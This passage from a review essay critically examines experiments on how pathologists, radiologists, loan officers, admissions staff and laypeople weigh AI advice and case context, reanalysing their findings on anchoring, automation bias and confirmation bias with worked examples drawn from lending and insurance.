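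Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Automation bias could explain the 31%, but the workers might have got these tables just as wrong by themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group without the AI's figures and did not record the workers' own estimates.

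### Specialists who judged the same images twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of experts' weight on advice. They asked 28 pathology specialists, over half with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, the specialists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

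The specialists' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how closely the final answers followed each specialist's own estimate and the AI's. A coefficient of 0.41 on the AI's estimate means that, for the same specialist estimate, the final answer was on average 4.1 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher.

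| | Coefficient on own estimate | Coefficient on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues treat the coefficients on the AI's estimate as evidence of anchoring, and the increase under the countdown as evidence that time pressure strengthens it. But if the AI and the specialists were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the specialists should have given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Coefficients of 0.41 and 0.48 therefore don't show that the specialists relied on the AI too much.

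They may not even measure how far the AI pulled them, because no one judged the images twice without it. A specialist who ignored the AI completely would still give somewhat different answers after two weeks. Those new answers and the AI's estimates would both tend towards the truth, and the regression would count the resemblance as influence. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the specialist's first answer, second answer and the AI's estimate all have independent errors of 15 points. The expected coefficient on the ignored AI is then

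(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/15² + 1/30²) = 4/9, or about 0.44

Rosbach and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.44 across all the images. Real specialists probably repeat many of their own errors, which would make the spurious coefficient smaller, so the AI may well have had some influence. A comparison with a group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much influence it had.

The comparison under time pressure has a related weakness. Without the AI, specialists were less accurate when they had to hurry, and a less accurate first estimate tends to get a smaller coefficient even if nobody relies on the AI more. A second measure of reliance, which runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54. But it ignores the direction of the change. A specialist who first says 30%, sees the AI say 40% and then says 20% gets a reliance score of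 0.33 despite moving away from the AI's estimate.

The AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the specialist's own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that specialists partly recognised poor advice but could not disregard it. That is possible, but sorting the cases this way would produce some of the gap anyway, because a second answer that is closer to the truth also tends to be closer to whichever earlier estimate was better.

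Some genetic tests require tumour cells to make up at least 25% of a sample. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), a specialist who had been on the correct side of this threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues count these cases as automation bias. In another 29, the specialist followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. Switches towards the AI therefore put slightly more judgements on the wrong side of the threshold than on the correct side, even though the average error fell. A credit model could likewise improve reviewers' estimates of risk without improving their decisions near the cut-off. There were 19 switches to the wrong side with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

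More experienced specialists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four categories of experience, or 0.18 between specialists with less than five years and those with more than 15. Only two specialists were in the lowest category. Specialists who were more confident in their first estimate also relied slightly less on the AI (0.03 per point on a five-point scale), while those who were more confident in their final answer had relied on it more (0.08 per point). Relying on the AI may have raised their final confidence, rather than the reverse, because agreeing with it is reassuring. Since the AI improved the average estimate, the experienced specialists may have lost some accuracy by relying on it less.

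### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied 227 professional radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists saw some cases with only the X-ray and others with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions or both. In one version of the experiment, they read the same case twice in a row, and in another they returned to it after two weeks, so the researchers could compare judgements with and without the AI. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five other radiologists.

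The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their performance improved when the AI's predictions were confident and worsened when the predictions were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve the radiologists' judgements.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the information correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

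An invented case shows how these errors combine. A radiologist starts with no opinion, and the X-ray seems to favour a disease by 3 to 1. The AI's prediction counts against it by 6 to 1. If the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are independent, the correct odds are 2 to 1 against, or a 33% probability of disease. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight, by using the square root of 6 (about 2.4), arrives at 55% and still thinks disease is more likely than not. If the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist's reading adds nothing, and the correct probability is 14%.

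When the radiologist and the AI disagree like this, both errors favour the radiologist's original opinion. When they agree, ignoring the evidence they share makes the radiologist too sure. If both opinions favour disease by 3 to 1 because of the same shadow, the probability is 75%, but a radiologist who treats them as independent will put it at 90%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, cases should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This challenges the usual practice of referring a difficult loan to a person who sees the score.

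### Admissions officers and a randomly chosen score

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real admissions decisions at a selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, using the same method but different years of data. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random. The models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, and the average gap in those cases was about two points.

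Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. There was also no sign of it among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, although they were much more likely to be admitted.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and their results rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. However, only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores were admitted, so a one-point increase would have raised a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers did not follow the score mechanically, but it may have influenced them modestly.

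Every applicant had a score, and the officers did not record a judgement before seeing it. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant. It is also impossible to say whether relying more on the score would have been better, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

### Why the results differ

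The researchers disagree partly because they used different standards. Rosbach and colleagues count any systematic movement towards the AI as anchoring, so they treat a weight of 0.44 as evidence of bias. Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists with a calculated ideal, so if the ideal weight were 0.8, they would call 0.44 too low. The same behaviour could therefore count as overreliance in one paper and neglect in the other.

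The designs also differ in how much they reveal about what people would have concluded without the model.

| Experiment | Own estimate from each person | Comparison without the output | Standard for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, first | No | None | Students' actual results |
| Rastogi and colleagues, second | No | Separate group | Students' actual results |
| COMPAS with altered scores | No | None | None for the risk ratings |
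| Beck and colleagues | No | None | Figures checked by experts |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, two weeks earlier | Same people, always first | Expert-verified cell labels |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, in two of three versions | Same people | Panel of five radiologists |
| Lee and colleagues | No | None | None |

Experiments that record yes-or-no decisions will also tend to find smaller effects than those that record numbers. Suppose a score is two percentage points too high and a reviewer gives it a weight of 0.4. The reviewer's estimate of the risk rises by 0.8 points, but the decision changes only if the estimate was within 0.8 points of the cut-off. Most university applicants are far from the cut-off, so the score could shift officers' opinions and still leave nearly all decisions unchanged. Referred loans are selected because they are close to the cut-off, so a small shift is more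 likely to change the decision.

The form of the output probably matters too. The AI in the pathology experiment gave a percentage, which was what the pathologists had to provide, so they could adopt it or average it with their own. The admissions score roughly indicated which applications deserved attention, and officers had to turn it into a decision themselves. An underwriter who sees a proposed price is more like the pathologists, and one who sees a fraud score is more like the admissions officers.

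People also resist an output more easily when they can check it. In the emissions task, most workers caught a mistyped digit but few caught a misapplied rule, although the layout and the supposed AI were the same in both cases. Independent information, such as the recommendation letters that admissions officers could read and the models had not used, gives people a reason to disagree. It may not be enough, since participants in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment had information that the model lacked and still followed many of its mistakes.

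Expertise and high stakes don't reliably protect people from a model's influence. Lee and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. They also cite De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Both groups were professionals making serious decisions, but they may have differed in the information available to them, the rules of their workplace or the quality of the scores. None of the main experiments varied expertise or stakes while keeping the task and the output the same, so how much each contributes is unknown.

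## Experiments on the other information shown with a case

A reviewer can make a biased decision even when the model is right, because the context of a case also influences judgement. Some of that context is real evidence, such as a fraud flag, which usually means that a claim is riskier than average. Other context, such as the strength of the previous applicant's file, should make no difference.

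### The cases seen just before

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) used data from an earlier experiment in India to test whether the previous case affects the decision on the current one. Loan officers with an average of ten years in banking judged real small-business applications that banks had already processed. Each session had six files in random order. The officers knew that the order was random, that about two thirds of the loans in the pool had performed well, and that their decisions would not affect real borrowers.

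Officers on the weakest incentive scheme were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file if they had approved the one before it. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the gap was 23 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the order of the files reversed 9% of these officers' decisions. The results were similar when they allowed for whether the current loan was a good one, so the alternation produced mistakes. (They counted loans that the original bank had rejected as bad, although some of those borrowers might have repaid.)

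The weakest scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval and nothing for a rejection, so accuracy did not raise officers' pay. When pay depended on accuracy, the gap among the moderate officers fell to 5 points, and across all officers it was no longer distinguishable from zero. More experienced officers, and those who spent longer on a file, also alternated less.

Most sessions in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the next file was good 60% of the time after a good one and 80% of the time after a bad one. This complicates the results, because an officer who noticed the pattern would have been right to alternate. But nobody had told the officers about it, and those with the most to gain from noticing it alternated least.

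Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. People expect a random sequence to alternate more than it does, so an officer who has just approved a loan expects the next application to be worse even before opening the file. A contrast effect, in which an ordinary file looks weak beside a strong one, could also explain the result. The quality of the previous file should then matter, but it did not once the researchers controlled for whether the officer had approved that file. They can't rule out contrast, however, because their measure of quality was imperfect.

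Either effect may be especially strong in referred cases, because a reviewer may be working through a queue of similar, borderline loans. In the same paper, baseball umpires were less likely to call a strike just after calling one, and this tendency was ten to fifteen times stronger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. Asylum judges also tended to alternate between granting and denying asylum, and this tendency was about three times stronger when two successive applicants had the same nationality.

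Other research seems to show that earlier cases pull the next decision towards them. Echterhof, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who reviewed applications to an American graduate programme. On their main measure, the more decisions a reviewer had made since last favouring admission, the less likely the reviewer was to favour it in the current case (a correlation of −0.25). Their opening example describes the opposite effect, in which a borderline applicant gets in after a run of weak ones.

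That correlation does not show that order influenced anyone. Reviewers chose the order of their files, and some were probably stricter than others. Suppose one reviewer admits half of their applicants, another admits a tenth, and neither pays any attention to order. If they handle equal numbers of files, 43% of the decisions that directly follow an admission will be admissions, because most of those decisions belong to the lenient reviewer. After three rejections in a row, only 16% of decisions will be admissions, because most belong to the strict reviewer. The paper's simple correlation does not adjust for differences in strictness.

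Echterhof and colleagues also used a prediction model to correct decisions they considered anchored, which raised agreement with the admissions committee by about 2%. The correction could only turn rejections into admissions, and the model matched the committee's decisions 98% to 99% of the time. Overruling rejections with such a model would raise agreement whether or not the reviewers were biased.

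*What's in a Face?* provides better evidence that the two effects can coexist. In this experiment, 250 students rated photos of borrowers from 0 to 10 and decided on loan applications. Their ratings were 0.045 points higher for each extra point they had given the previous photo, but they were 4.4 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. The analysis compared each student with their own average, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, makes successive decisions look more opposed than they are. The true alternation between loan decisions was therefore probably somewhat weaker, and the carry-over between ratings somewhat stronger.

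The type of answer may explain the difference. Someone who has to give a number can start from the previous one and adjust too little, which is ordinary anchoring. Someone answering yes or no may instead have a rough idea of how many approvals are normal, so a rejection seems due after an approval. If so, a claims handler's settlement figures would move towards the previous figure, while decisions to pay or refuse would tend to go against the previous decision. The experiment did not test this explanation, and both effects were small.

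### The reason for referral and colleagues' notes

The best-known experiments on misleading background information come from forensic science. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgement.

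Studies of misleading context need a comparison group, because experts sometimes contradict their earlier judgements even without such context. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each from their own past work, and added a misleading story, such as a suspect's confession, to half of the pairs. The examiners changed 4 of 24 judgements on pairs with a story and 2 of 24 on pairs without one. The sample was far too small to show how much the stories affected their judgements.

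In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used DNA evidence from a rape case. The original analysts knew that an accomplice had implicated the suspect, and they concluded that he could have contributed to the sample. Of 17 other analysts who saw the data without this background, only one agreed, 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Differences in laboratory practice could account for some of this disagreement.

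Some forensic scientists recommend revealing information in stages, a procedure called sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can revise the first judgement but must document the change. A colleague who manages the case withholds facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

A flag for suspected fraud resembles the misleading stories in some ways, but it also carries legitimate information. Suppose 2% of all water claims are false, but 10% of flagged ones are. A handler who sees the flag should raise the estimate from 2% to 10% before opening any documents. In the water claim described earlier, the photo of the stained floor fits a sudden leak and a slow one equally well, so it should leave the estimate at 10%. But if the flag makes the stain look three times as likely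 in a false claim as in an honest one, the handler's estimate rises to 25%. The handler has counted the flag twice, once in setting the base rate and again in reading the photo.

Handlers can also double count evidence without misreading anything. The customer in that example had raised the cover seven weeks before the claim, which contributed to the high fraud score. A handler who starts from the 10% and then treats the increase as new evidence will become too suspicious.

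An experiment could separate the legitimate influence of a flag from the bias. Researchers would show handlers the same claim with or without the flag and ask how likely fraud is overall and how well the photo alone fits a slow leak. The flag should change the answer about fraud but not the one about the photo.

The forensic analogy is imperfect because a fingerprint examiner answers one narrow question and leaves the court to combine the answer with the other evidence. A claims handler has to do both, so the flag can't stay hidden permanently. The handler can also use it to see which claims deserve extra checks. An insurer could still have the handler record what the photo and the plumber's report show before seeing the flag, and an interface could delay showing a model's score in the same way. But a handler who receives only suspicious claims will know that each one was flagged, so the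 insurer would have to mix in ordinary claims.

Colleagues' notes raise the same problem less obviously. The note that the customer was "vague about the date" gives a colleague's interpretation without the evidence for it. If the note gave the two dates the customer mentioned, the handler could judge whether the difference was suspicious.

### A borrower's photo

The photo experiment, described in the registry entry *Facial Recognition and Loan Approval* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2019), tested whether a personal detail helps people make better loan decisions. In May 2019, students at Peking University each judged 120 real applications for small cash loans of 500 to 5,000 yuan. Every application had more than 20 background facts, such as occupation, credit score and number of recent applications elsewhere. A student saw either these facts alone or the facts with one of three additions, which were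 the borrower's photo, a credit score that an algorithm had calculated from the photo, and the student's own earlier rating of the photo. Students earned money for correct decisions. For applicants whom the lender had rejected, the researchers used a prediction of repayment in place of a real outcome.

The photos seemed to contain useful information. A model that used only the background facts classified 78.6% of borrowers correctly, and one that also used the algorithm's photo score classified 87.2% correctly. Yet *What's in a Face?* reports that facial information did not improve the students' decisions, because they misjudged the photos and then relied on them too heavily. The students gave higher ratings than the repayment records justified to borrowers who were attractive, were formally dressed or had faces resembling their own.

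The students' ratings of the photos were strongly related to their approvals, with a coefficient of 4.5 in a statistical model that controlled for the background facts. The coefficient for actual repayment was 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Part of the link with approvals may have arisen because students rated these photos while judging the application and thought better of a face that came with a good file.

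These participants were not skilled lenders. They were right about 60% of the time in the early rounds without a photo. Roughly 77% of the lender's borrowers repaid, so approving everyone would have done better. Professionals would probably make better use of the background facts, but it is unknown whether they would also discount the photo. The researchers registered the experiment about six months after it ended, so registration could not have limited their choice of analyses.

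Older evidence from actual lending is consistent with this. *Love & Loans* (Ravina, 2025), a reissued study of online loan requests from 2007, found that beautiful applicants were 1.54% more likely to get a loan than others with similar finances. They paid interest rates similar to those of average-looking borrowers but defaulted more often. The study was observational, so lenders may also have responded to something else correlated with looks.

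A detail can therefore improve a model's prediction but be useless or harmful when shown to a reviewer. Better prediction alone does not justify scoring faces, which could bring ethnicity or disability into a credit decision.

### Irrelevant numbers, and the model as a correction

A model output can act as an anchor, but it can also weaken the effect of another anchor. Suppose an underwriter would price a risk at €10,000, but an unrelated figure in the file raises the estimate to €12,000. The model proposes €10,000, and the underwriter gives it a weight of 0.6. The final price is 0.4 × 12,000 + 0.6 × 10,000, or €10,800, so only 40% of the first anchor's effect remains. This works only if the irrelevant figure has not also influenced the model, as last year's premium might have.

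*Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could reduce anchoring in two online experiments with 390 participants in Germany. Participants estimated the market price of six used cars, and half of the listings came with a garage advert showing a price of €60,000. In one experiment, participants also saw each car's asking price. Some saw an AI traffic light, which was green if the asking price was within 10% of the model's valuation and red if it was more than 20% away. Others saw an explanation of how the car's features affected the valuation, and some saw both.

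Without an asking price, the advert raised the average estimate from €9,419 to €10,419. The evidence for this effect is weak (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test, or about 0.09 in a two-sided test). When the asking price was shown, the advert made no detectable difference. The model valued the six cars at about €14,000 on average, so the increase happened to bring the average estimate closer to the model's valuation.

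Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light reduced anchoring on unfair asking prices, based on comparing cars with a red light to cars with a green one. People who saw a red light gave estimates only about €460 further below the asking price than people who had no help, or about €110 further when they also had the explanation. There was also little excess anchoring to correct, since people without help already valued the red-light cars about €5,300 below the asking price on average, while the model's estimates were about €4,200 below it.

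The green light had a clearer effect. Without help, people valued the fairly priced cars about €5,500 below the asking price, although the model's valuations were only about €1,100 below it. The light alone brought estimates about €1,900 closer to the asking price, and the light with the explanation brought them about €2,700 closer. Here the model's output corrected people's judgement by indicating that they could trust the asking price. Across all the cars, however, neither version of the traffic light significantly reduced the average error, even though the researchers measured error against the model's own valuations.

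The experiments never compared the traffic light with the advert alone, because the light needed an asking price to assess. The explanation by itself did not significantly change estimates when the advert was present. It listed the features that raised or lowered the car's value but did not give participants another price to adjust their estimates towards.

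## Experiments on which evidence reviewers favour

Confirmation bias depends on what a reviewer already thinks about a case, unlike the effects that an irrelevant advert or the decision on the previous file can have. Reviewers may accept a model output more readily when it matches their own estimate, read an explanation selectively, or look mainly for support once they lean one way. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others. Readier acceptance of matching outputs is the most studied and the hardest to tell apart from good judgement, because agreement between two imperfect opinions is a sign that both are right.

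### Why agreement deserves some trust

Suppose each case has two possible answers, a reviewer is right on 70% of cases, a model is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of cases and both are wrong on 6%, so when they agree they are right about 90% of the time (56/62). The reviewer should therefore be more confident after the model agrees. But if the reviewer is also wrong on every case that the model gets wrong, both are right on 70% of cases and both are wrong on 20%. They are then right only 78% of the time when they agree (70/90), slightly less often than the model alone.

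A reviewer's agreement with a model is also evidence about the model's accuracy. If a reviewer thinks a new model is equally likely to be good (right on 90% of cases) or mediocre (right on 60%), and the reviewer is right 75% of the time, one agreement should raise the probability that the model is good to 56%, and one disagreement should lower it to 40%. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, one disagreement should lower it to 25%. Experts therefore have more reason than novices to distrust a model that contradicts them.

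The same logic applies to numerical estimates if the model is usually close but sometimes badly wrong. Suppose the reviewer's typical error is 10 points, and the model's is 5 points on half of the cases and 30 on the rest, but the reviewer can't tell which cases are which. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weight on the model's estimate is about 0.57 when the two estimates are 10 points apart, but only 0.11 when they are 40 apart, because the model's estimate is then probably one of its bad ones.

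### Advice that matches a first judgement

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI recommendation about triage. According to later papers, participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of advice that differed from their opinion. These results show that agreement affects trust, but not that it affects trust too much, because an unbiased person would show the same pattern if their expertise was real.

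In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to examine the bias more directly. They analysed estimates that 28 pathology specialists made first without an AI and then with one, apparently the same estimates as in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They studied false confirmation, in which an AI repeats a person's mistake and the person takes this as support. They cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of those doctors revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. Shared mistakes can evidently do a lot of harm, but even an unbiased doctor has little reason to revise a decision that a second opinion supports.

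The first analysis covered judgements in which the specialist's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was wrong by more than five points. For every 10 points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 6 points from the AI's. Final estimates were therefore closest to the AI's when the first estimates had also been close to it. But a specialist who always gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.39 would produce the same pattern, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weight could explain the result.

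The researchers therefore compared the weights directly. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the specialist's own, the final answer had a coefficient of 0.60 on the AI's estimate and 0.25 on the specialist's. When the gap was larger, the coefficients were 0.43 and 0.47. They conclude that specialists gave more weight to advice that confirmed their errors.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Two estimates within 15 points of each other tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from a regression which one the final answer followed. The groups also differed in more than distance, because the 78 judgements in the close group included only cases in which the AI was wrong and all three estimates erred in the same direction, while the other 139 did not have to meet either condition. Even a real difference in weights could be sensible, since the AI made large errors on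 some images and a distant estimate therefore deserved less weight.

Specialists were also more confident when the AI shared their error (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24 when its estimate was further away). This is worrying because every final answer in the comparison was wrong. However, the two averages come from different images, and some images may have made specialists confident even without the AI.

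Rosbach and colleagues expected a ten-second countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but report that it weakened it. They measured the gap that remained between the specialist's final estimate and the AI's, which fell with the countdown from 6.5 to 5.6 points for every 10 points of initial disagreement. The gap would also shrink if hurried specialists gave the AI more weight in every case, as the paper suggests they did, so this result is not separate evidence about confirmation bias.

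A more recent experiment isolated the effect of agreement by controlling what the AI recommended. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 laypeople eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken recommendation and then decided again. The researchers scripted four recommendations to agree with the participant's initial choice and four to contradict it. Some recommendations used a human-like voice and others a machine-like one, but the type of voice made no detectable difference.

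Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues concede that people who deferred to the AI would produce the same contrast, since agreement gives them nothing to change. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is the change in confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after the AI agreed but fell by only 0.09 after it contradicted them. They argue that someone who weighed both kinds of evidence equally would have lost about as much confidence as they gained.

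With three diagnoses to choose from, an unbiased participant can gain more confidence when the AI agrees than they lose when it contradicts them. Suppose a participant gives their first choice a probability of 60% and each alternative 20%, and the AI is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong diagnosis 15% of the time. Agreement should raise the participant's confidence to about 88%, a gain of 28 points. After a contradiction, the AI's diagnosis becomes the most likely, at 54%, so the participant should switch to it and report confidence only 6 points lower than before.

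The separate figures for people who switched diagnosis and those who did not are more informative. Those who switched became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), and those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (by 0.36). That loss is small compared with a gain of 0.96, which could reflect bias, but participants probably also kept their diagnosis more often when the AI's argument seemed weak to them, and a weak argument should not reduce confidence much.

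Final decisions took about 1.8 times as long after a contradiction as after agreement. Thinking harder about a conflict is reasonable, but in a credit department this pattern would mean reviewers spend the least time on files where they and the model have made the same mistake, such as reading a severance payment as no income.

### Lending and hiring with a "fair" or "generic" AI

People may also favour advice that fits their beliefs about groups of people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in their work on public-sector decisions, and distinguish it from automation bias. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. The objection to the psychologists' ratings also applies here, because an official with good judgement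 should trust such recommendations more.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with lending and hiring professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, they received 100 units of experimental money, which a project turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

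The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals said which characteristics mattered to them in an applicant and which type of applicant they preferred. Each then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. For this task, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not. Participants' pay depended on the actual performance of one of the applicants they had chosen.

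Participants paid little attention to the grades. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without. This fits algorithm aversion better than automation bias. However, the advantage of following the AI may be exaggerated, because the researchers built the models from the same 528 applicants and did not test them on new ones.

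The AI still influenced whom participants chose. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women instead of men, and also against Italians. Human oversight therefore did not stop a discriminatory model from affecting the outcome, even though participants mostly resisted its advice and knew that it used gender and nationality.

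Gaudeul and colleagues have described the role of participants' preferences in conflicting ways. In an early conference abstract, they wrote that decision makers tended to endorse suggestions that matched their discriminatory preferences. The published paper reports that preferences influenced choices just as much without an AI as with either version. Yet its conclusion again states that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its suggestions matched those preferences.

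These statements can all be true, because people agree more often with advice that matches their preferences. In the invented example below, a lender without AI has a 60% chance of picking the type of applicant she prefers. The table shows how often she would pick the applicant the AI recommends, or would have recommended.

| | No AI | AI adds 5 points whether or not it suits her | AI adds 10 points only when it suits her |
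|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended applicant is the type she prefers | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Recommended applicant is the other type | 40% | 45% | 40% |

In the middle column, the advice influences her equally whether or not it suits her. She looks selective because she follows advice that suits her 65% of the time and other advice 45% of the time, but this 20-point gap was already there without the AI. In the last column, the gap grows to 30 points because she gives weight only to advice she likes. This is selective adherence, and it would make preferences matter more when people have an AI.

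Gaudeul and colleagues found no such increase. Their data support the claim that professionals act on their own preferences with or without an AI, but not the stronger claim that they selectively accept its advice. The result also counts against the worry that biased people could use a fair AI's neutral grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. The study could have missed a small effect, because the AI influenced choices too weakly for selective use of it to make much difference.

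In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether its recommendations or their own decisions had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers can't know how much to trust a model when it agrees with them.

### What people take from an explanation

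Reviewers can be more selective with an explanation than with a bare score, because they can accept one part and ignore another. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), a working paper later revised and published in a journal, tested whether explanations change what people believe about borrowers. The 607 online participants played investors who could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger. Investors ended with 20 units if the borrower repaid and with nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

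Investors saw ten characteristics of each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay. About half of the investors also saw coloured bars showing how strongly each characteristic counted for or against repayment. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. Nobody learned any outcomes until the end, so seeing who repaid could not explain changes in the last round.

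The bars showed competitiveness as the strongest sign that a borrower would not repay. They also showed that patient borrowers were more likely to repay and male borrowers less likely. Agreeableness hardly mattered, although the investors had initially treated it as one of the most important characteristics.

| Characteristic | Average strength shown by the bars | Change in influence while the bars were visible, compared with the group without them | Change in influence after the AI was gone, compared with the first round |
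|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.13 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
| Patience | 0.07 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Gender | 0.07 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −4.7 | No clear change |

The changes are in percentage points of lending probability per standard deviation of the characteristic. While the bars were visible, investors followed them, giving more weight to the first three characteristics and less to agreeableness. After the AI was gone, the increases partly remained, but agreeableness regained its old influence. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that investors kept what supported their existing beliefs and dropped what contradicted a strong one.

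The asymmetry may also have arisen because long bars are easier to remember, since the bars for competitiveness were long and those for agreeableness short. The main evidence that people resist contrary explanations also comes from a single characteristic, agreeableness. Openness, which the bars also presented as fairly unimportant, did lose influence afterwards. Bauer and colleagues reply that investors initially held a weaker belief about openness. That is plausible, but an unbiased person would also revise a weak belief more than a strong one. They also compared investors who had initially ranked agreeableness first with those who had not. Only the second group seemed to reduce its weight on agreeableness, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

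Trust in the AI affected how much people learned. Investors who estimated that the AI was right at least 75% of the time changed how they used several characteristics after it was gone. The others changed little except their use of openness. Even the trusting group kept its belief in agreeableness.

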